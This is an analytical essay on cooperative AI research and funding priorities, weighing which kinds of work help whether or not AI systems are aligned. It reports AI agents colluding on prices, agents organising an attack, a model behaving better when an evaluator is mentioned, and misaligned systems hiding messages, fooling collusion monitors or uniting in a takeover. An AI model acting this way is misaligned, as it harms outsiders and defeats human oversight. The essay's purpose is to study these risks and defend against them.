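If advanced AI systems would learn to cooperate whatever researchers do, we might expect cooperation to improve as models become more capable. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 only partly supports this. The coding agents in *CooperBench* worked badly together, even though companies have strong reasons to want good teamwork from them, so being good at a task doesn't automatically make agents good at doing it together. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did organise themselves on a large scale. But they may have had little to bargain over, so the attack is better evidence that agents can communicate than that they can resolve conflicts.

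Some of the evidence on AI systems with conflicting interests comes from collusion. In the pricing simulations, GPT-4 colluded more successfully than weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.6 later arranged an agreement with its competitors. These results fit the hypothesis that advanced AI systems would learn to cooperate whatever researchers do, and contrast with results from 2024, when most models failed to preserve a shared resource.

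Willingness to cooperate shows no such pattern. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered newer models a secret advantage, the answers depended more on the wording than on how recent the model was. In its course, the foundation describes current language models as very accommodating and not very strategic, and expects this to change. An accommodating model may reach many deals because it gives way easily, so its success is poor evidence of how well two hard bargainers would do.

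Even a clear upward trend in cooperation wouldn't show that greater capability caused it, because developers also trained newer models differently from older ones. If developers had used research on cooperation to train the newer models, their success would suggest that the research had worked. To test this, researchers would need to compare models of different capability that had received the same training in cooperation, or none.

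### When systems learn, and with whom

Research can matter even if AI systems would eventually learn to cooperate without it, because it can change when they learn. Suppose that AI systems will be able to wage a destructive war in four years, that people will have reliable tests for collusion in five, and that special research would let the systems learn to bargain well in three years instead of six.

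With the research, systems can negotiate a year before they can wage war, but they can also collude for two years before people have the tests. Without it, the tests are ready in time, but systems can wage war for two years before they are good at avoiding it. The research changes only when systems learn to cooperate, but this replaces one danger with another. Work on the tests would help in either case if it made them available early enough.

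Developers who act early may also have an advantage over the systems they build. Torges argues that developers don't yet know which way of settling disputes would favour them, so they have less to fight over. They could agree on compatible training methods or build one system together. He also suggests tournaments in which different companies' systems practise with each other before release. But requiring every new system to be compatible with existing ones might lead companies to race to release theirs first and set the terms for later ones.

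Such tournaments could also weaken the checks that companies run on their AI systems. A company may choose another developer's system to check its own because the two have never learned to deal with each other. Practice that helps the two systems divide resources peacefully might also help them agree to hide a fault in the one being checked. Developers could limit this risk by keeping checking systems out of the tournaments.

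Researchers could also include people among the partners that AI systems practise with. A system that has practised only with other AI systems may treat a person's slow reply as a refusal, or fail to recognise which human promises it can rely on. If systems will become good at making deals anyway, people have reason to take part in this practice while they can still change how the systems learn.

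## Which research on cooperation helps whether or not AI systems are aligned?

A funder who can't tell whether future AI systems will serve people can still look for research that does good either way. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin recommended this in a March 2022 seminar, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) series. They warned that skills that help an agent do well among other agents can harm society, even when they are central to cooperation. They wanted the foundation to favour skills that robustly raise social welfare over skills that are just as useful for harm. They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence".

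A skill can be good on average without being robustly good. Suppose a skill does 3 units of good in nine situations out of ten and 20 units of harm in the tenth. Its average effect is +0.7, but if the harmful situation is twice as common, the average falls to −1.6. A skill that does 1 unit of good in every situation averages +1 however common each situation is, so a funder can support it without forecasting how AI will turn out.

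### How to measure cooperative intelligence

Clifton and Martin argued that nobody can tell whether the field is making differential progress without a rigorous definition and measure of cooperative intelligence. They described their own work on both as early-stage. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, which Clifton and seminar discussant José Hernández-Orallo later helped write, offers a fuller version of that work. Its focus on mutual gains with many partners builds on Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

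To measure how well an agent cooperates, researchers put it into many situations where mutual gains are possible. In some, most players are copies of the agent, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few uncooperative newcomers join. In others, the agent is the newcomer and has to learn the conventions the other players follow. The agent's score depends on the share of players who end up cooperating.

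The organisers of a 2024 contest used this method on agents from 25 teams, all built on the same small language model. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best agents differed most from a simple baseline in their skill at persuasion. This complicates differential progress, because persuasion is also useful to a manipulator. In one of the five settings, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages, but the contest does not separately score the boss's losses from a strike.

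The Cooperative AI Foundation comes closer to what Clifton and Martin wanted. In its funding policy, it uses the term "cooperative capabilities" only for capabilities that increase social welfare in a wide range of environments. In the earlier example of two colluding firms, the agents succeed if we count only the players' mutual gains, because they gain $4 for their owners, but they fail by the foundation's standard because total surplus falls by $10. The foundation concedes that researchers still have to work out which skills make up cooperative intelligence.

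### Seven kinds of research in four situations

The table below applies Clifton and Martin's idea to seven kinds of research, though the entries are not theirs. The first column covers loyal delegates whose deals affect nobody else. The second covers loyal delegates that profit at the expense of outsiders, as price-fixing agents do. The last two columns cover misaligned systems, first when they fight one another and then when they join forces against people. E marks entries supported by experiments or data, and J marks entries based on judgment.

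| Research | Loyal delegates | Loyal delegates, harmed outsiders | Misaligned systems in conflict | Misaligned systems in alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing spite | Good (J) | Little effect (J) | Good (J) | Unclear (J) |
| Detecting collusion | Slightly bad (J) | Good (E) | Little effect (J) | Good (J) |
| Measuring how agents treat outsiders | Little effect (J) | Good (J) | Good (J) | Unclear (E) |
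| Helping people and institutions cooperate | Good (E) | Good (J) | Good (J) | Good (J) |
| Agreements open to every affected party | Little effect (J) | Good (J) | Good (J) | Little effect (J) |
| General negotiating skill | Good (E) | Bad (E) | Good (J) | Bad (J) |
| Private coordination between agents | Good (E) | Bad (E) | Good (J) | Bad (J) |

Only 7 of the 28 entries are based on evidence, and only one of those 7 is about misaligned systems. Most of the first five kinds of research help by reducing the harm to everyone else (*X* in the rule for human welfare). The last two mainly increase the agents' own gain, which benefits people only if the agents are loyal.

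Preventing spite helps people whose AI delegates are loyal, because a spiteful delegate may reject a good deal just because the other side would also gain. It does little for the customers of a cartel, since pricing agents collude for profit, and it might even hurt them slightly if a spiteful agent would have undercut its rival. Among misaligned systems, less spite makes it easier to agree on a truce and on how to divide what they seize, but it also gives the winners less reason to make anyone suffer. The Cooperative AI Foundation also funds research on whether traits like a lack of spite survive further training, since a company could bring spite back by training a harmless model to win.

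Tools for detecting collusion help most when deals between AI systems could harm outsiders. Rose and colleagues built detectors that identified colluding blackjack players almost perfectly, but the detectors did less well when agents colluded without being instructed to. If all the deals are harmless, such tools only use up resources and raise false alarms. If the systems are at war, the tools would find little collusion and might even disrupt secret peace talks. They would be most valuable against an alliance of misaligned systems, but they are also most likely to fail there, because capable systems might hide their messages better or control the monitor.

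Researchers have paid less attention to how agents treat outsiders. Tilli lists properties of agents that probably affect how their interactions turn out, including altruism, spite, deception and the habit of looking for Pareto improvements, but has no separate entry for how much harm to outsiders an agent will accept. Researchers could measure this by offering two agents a deal worth 4 to their principals and raising the harm to a third party from 0 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Agents that still accept at 16 are ignoring the third party. The test should let the agents discover the harm themselves, because the models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested often refused an offer when somebody called it unfair and accepted it otherwise.

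Such a test would find nothing if loyal delegates harm nobody, but if they do harm outsiders, companies and regulators could use it to choose better agents. Developers could also use it to find out that a system would be careless of bystanders in a conflict, before the system is powerful enough to start one. But a system hiding its plans would try to pass. Claude Sonnet 5 has already behaved better when the prompt mentioned an evaluator, refusing every secret tool whenever it did. A false pass could lead people to trust a member of a hostile alliance.

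Agreements open to every affected party would let outsiders accept, refuse or ask for compensation. In the earlier example, two of three flat owners traded votes for a roof terrace and a garden studio. When each project was worth 7 to its owner, those two gained 1 each and the third lost 6. They couldn't afford to compensate the third owner, so requiring everyone's consent would block this harmful trade. When each project was worth 10, the two gained 4 each. They could pay the third owner 6 and still keep 2 between them, so this useful trade could go ahead with everyone's consent.

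This gets harder with more people. The third owner could demand almost all of the 8 that the others gain, and if a deal affects thousands of people, any one of them could block it. Researchers would have to find rules that protect outsiders without giving each of them a veto. These rules would add little where a deal affects nobody outside it. Between misaligned systems at war, they could give people a say in the truce, but an alliance that could win without people would have no reason to let them join.

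### Research that helps in every column

Research that helps people and institutions cooperate comes closest to passing Clifton and Martin's test. It could produce better voting methods, for example, or tools that help large groups find a compromise.

Even if AI systems loyally represent people, those people still have to agree on rules for the systems and settle disputes among themselves. Research on this is about people, so evidence from human societies is relevant. Knack and Keefer found that incomes grew faster in countries where more people trusted strangers, although this was only a correlation.

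If loyal delegates are harming outsiders, the outsiders can do better by acting together. In the example of the two colluding firms, buyers got $18 of surplus. They could get $27 by bargaining together, and the firms would also gain. If the buyers instead persuaded a competition authority to break up the cartel, they would get $32.

People caught in a conflict between misaligned systems also gain by cooperating with one another. Suppose two regions can each stay neutral or side with one of the systems. The table shows how much the war would harm the first region for each combination of choices.

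| | Second region stays neutral | Second region takes a side |
|---|---|---|
| **First region stays neutral** | 2 | 6 |
| **First region takes a side** | 1 | 5 |

Each region loses less by taking a side, whatever the other does. If each decides alone, they end up on opposite sides and lose 5 each. If they can make and keep an agreement to stay neutral, they lose 2 each.

The same is true if the systems unite against people. Yudkowsky's 20 systems would gain by giving people an equal share if human opposition cut their chance of success to below about 95 per cent. Suppose scattered opposition cuts it to 97 per cent and organised opposition cuts it to 90 per cent. Under organised opposition, each system expects 4.5 per cent of the universe if it excludes people and about 4.8 per cent if it includes them. The systems might break their promise to share, but even if they offer nothing, organised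 opposition lowers the chance of a takeover by 7 percentage points.

Two things could reverse these results. Better tools for cooperation might mainly help people who are already well organised, such as Olson's lobbies. And if people came to depend on AI mediators, a mediator might belong to the alliance they were trying to resist. The safest projects would therefore serve scattered groups and use methods that people can check without trusting a single AI system. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *What Would Success Look Like* reports that participants at a retreat the foundation organised wanted to try such tools in places like California, Taiwan and Estonia, and called for more demonstrations of bargaining tools that are directly useful to people.

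### Research whose effect changes sign

General negotiating skill fails the test, as the numbers from earlier examples show.

| Situation | What better negotiation changes | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal delegates | They close a deal worth 4 that would have failed | +4 |
| Loyal delegates, harmed outsiders | Two firms gain 4 and their customers lose 14 | −10 |
| Misaligned systems in conflict | The chance of a war that costs people 40 falls from 20 to 5 per cent | +6 |
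| Misaligned systems in alliance | The chance of a takeover that costs people 100 rises from 10 to 15 per cent | −5 |

We can't add these numbers up, because a unit of harm in a war or takeover could be far larger than a dollar of profit. But their signs differ between situations, so a funder has to know which situation the agents will be in.

Some evidence supports the first two signs. In Project Deal, agents running on the stronger model closed more deals, and in the pricing simulations GPT-4 kept prices high while weaker models had trouble doing so. The last two depend on the effect of better negotiation on the chances of war and takeover, which nobody has measured.

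Developers can't easily confine cooperative skill to the situations where it helps. An agent that learns to find the other side's lowest acceptable price can use this knowledge to arrange a sale, a cartel or a truce. Particular ways of making promises might be easier to confine. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint funding call published by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, invites research on commitments that bind each side only if the other is also bound, and on commitments that agents can verifiably revoke. An extortionist gains less from a promise that needs its victim's agreement, though two members of a cartel could still use such promises.

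Private coordination has the same pattern of benefits and harms. Some evidence for its benefits comes from the Stag Hunt, a game in which players can catch a stag only by hunting together but can each catch a hare alone. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that letting a mixed group of language models exchange a single word raised cooperation from zero to almost 50 per cent. But in the games Liar's Bar and Cleanup, private channels helped the partners and harmed the other players. Misaligned systems could use privacy to settle a dispute without revealing military secrets, or to plan a takeover.

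But communication doesn't have to be secret. The stag hunters would have done just as well if anyone could have overheard them. Research on open channels therefore helps agents get much of the benefit of communication while making plots harder. Agents need secrecy mainly to protect things like the highest price their principal will pay, and researchers could look for ways to hide only this kind of information.

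### How the Cooperative AI Foundation chooses

The Cooperative AI Foundation judges projects by their importance, neglectedness (whether anyone else is likely to do them) and tractability. It looks for improvements that will matter over the next 10 to 20 years or longer. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), it says it is unlikely to fund work aimed at commercially valuable results, because such work can usually attract other money. It prefers work with very large effects, such as tools that help vast populations make decisions or ways to avoid the worst conflicts involving AI, over narrower uses like coordinating self-driving cars.

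The Cooperative AI Foundation's two top priorities for that year were measuring agents' cooperative capabilities and measuring their dispositions. Under the first priority, it also offered funding for research on whether people can advance beneficial cooperative capabilities ahead of harmful ones. This is sensible, since the strategy depends on the answer.

The foundation also funds the measurement of harmful skills. Its list of recent grants includes 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to develop practical measures of AI systems' ability to coerce. The project has to account for the fact that some of the abilities used to coerce also make promises more credible.

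One of the Cooperative AI Foundation's strictest rules concerns opponent shaping, in which an agent steers what another agent learns. The foundation's course unit *Cooperative Agents* gives the example of two friends who choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert without talking to each other. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but both would rather go together than alone. If the Stravinsky lover always goes to Stravinsky, the other friend never has a good evening at the Bach concert and learns to stop going. A similar technique might teach a selfish agent to cooperate, but here it only gets one friend her favourite concert, and if both friends try it, each goes alone.

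In *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation says it is especially interested in techniques that meet three conditions. If everyone adopts the technique, it should lead to high social welfare, and nobody should gain by abandoning it. It should also work if some agents never adopt it. The stubborn concertgoer's method fails the first condition. The foundation says it will not fund such work if it thinks the added risk outweighs the benefit. That balance is hard to estimate, but applicants at least have to address the harm before they receive any money.

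The foundation's 2026 funding call, run with Schmidt Sciences and others, offers grants of up to $1 million. It goes further by excluding research aimed mainly at making AI agents more capable, including more capable of cooperating, unless the research has a clear safety motivation. According to Schmidt Sciences, adding a safety analysis afterwards doesn't make such research eligible. The rule would exclude most work on general negotiating skill.

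But the call also excludes projects whose main aim is to help people cooperate with one another, the only kind of research that is good in every column of the table. The funders exclude some topics because other programmes cover them or because they fall outside the call's technical focus, so the exclusion doesn't mean they think such work is harmful or unimportant. The call also rules out projects that try to make single agents more cooperative but test them only alone or in pairs, so work on preventing spite would probably qualify only if researchers tested its effect on a whole population of agents.

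### When protective research does harm

The Cooperative AI Foundation asks students in its course to name problems that would be good to solve soon and others that would be better left for later. It doesn't supply the answers, and points out that the importance of seat belts might have been hard to see before the first car accidents. Researchers who work on AI collusion have a similar problem, because the systems they worry about most don't exist yet.

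This uncertainty is a reason to delay some publications. Suppose a result has an 80 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm. Publishing it now does 4 units of good on average. If the researchers wait a year, the possible good falls to 9 units, but they learn which effect the result would have. They can then publish only in the good case, which does 7.2 units of good on average, so waiting is better. But waiting achieves very little if another team will publish the same result next month.

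Tests for collusion can also be used to train agents to collude. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion* invites researchers to create a major, complex environment for measuring how able and willing agents are to collude. A developer who wanted agents to collude could reward them for high scores in it. Researchers could share the environment only with people they trust, but that would make the results harder for others to check. The 2026 call asks for test environments that are both reproducible and safe enough for studying dangerous group behaviour, and these aims may conflict.

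Even a well-intentioned developer could make collusion harder to detect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents collude, and a detector catches 90 of them. If the developer removes those 90 and builds the next generation by copying the remaining 910, only about one per cent of the new agents will collude, but the colluding ones will all be copies of agents that the detector missed. The developer would do better to keep some detectors out of training and use them only for the final check.

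### If companies will develop these skills anyway

Some people in the field accept that cooperative skills are dangerous but think others will develop them regardless. They believe researchers should study these skills and steer their use rather than try to advance all of them. Tilli makes a similar point about properties that companies have strong financial reasons to build into agents and that governments are unlikely to be able to regulate. She suggests that it may be more useful to ask how to reduce the risks of these properties than whether to allow them.

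This is a good argument for studying negotiating skill but a poor one for improving it. Anyone who uses it to dismiss a project's danger has to explain why something that changes so little is worth funding. The argument is also easy to abuse, since every laboratory can say that its rivals would do the work anyway, and together the laboratories may bring that work forward by years.

Research on steering these skills avoids this problem if nobody else would do it. It seems likely that nobody else would test how agents treat outsiders because, as the foundation's course points out, most people would choose an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first.
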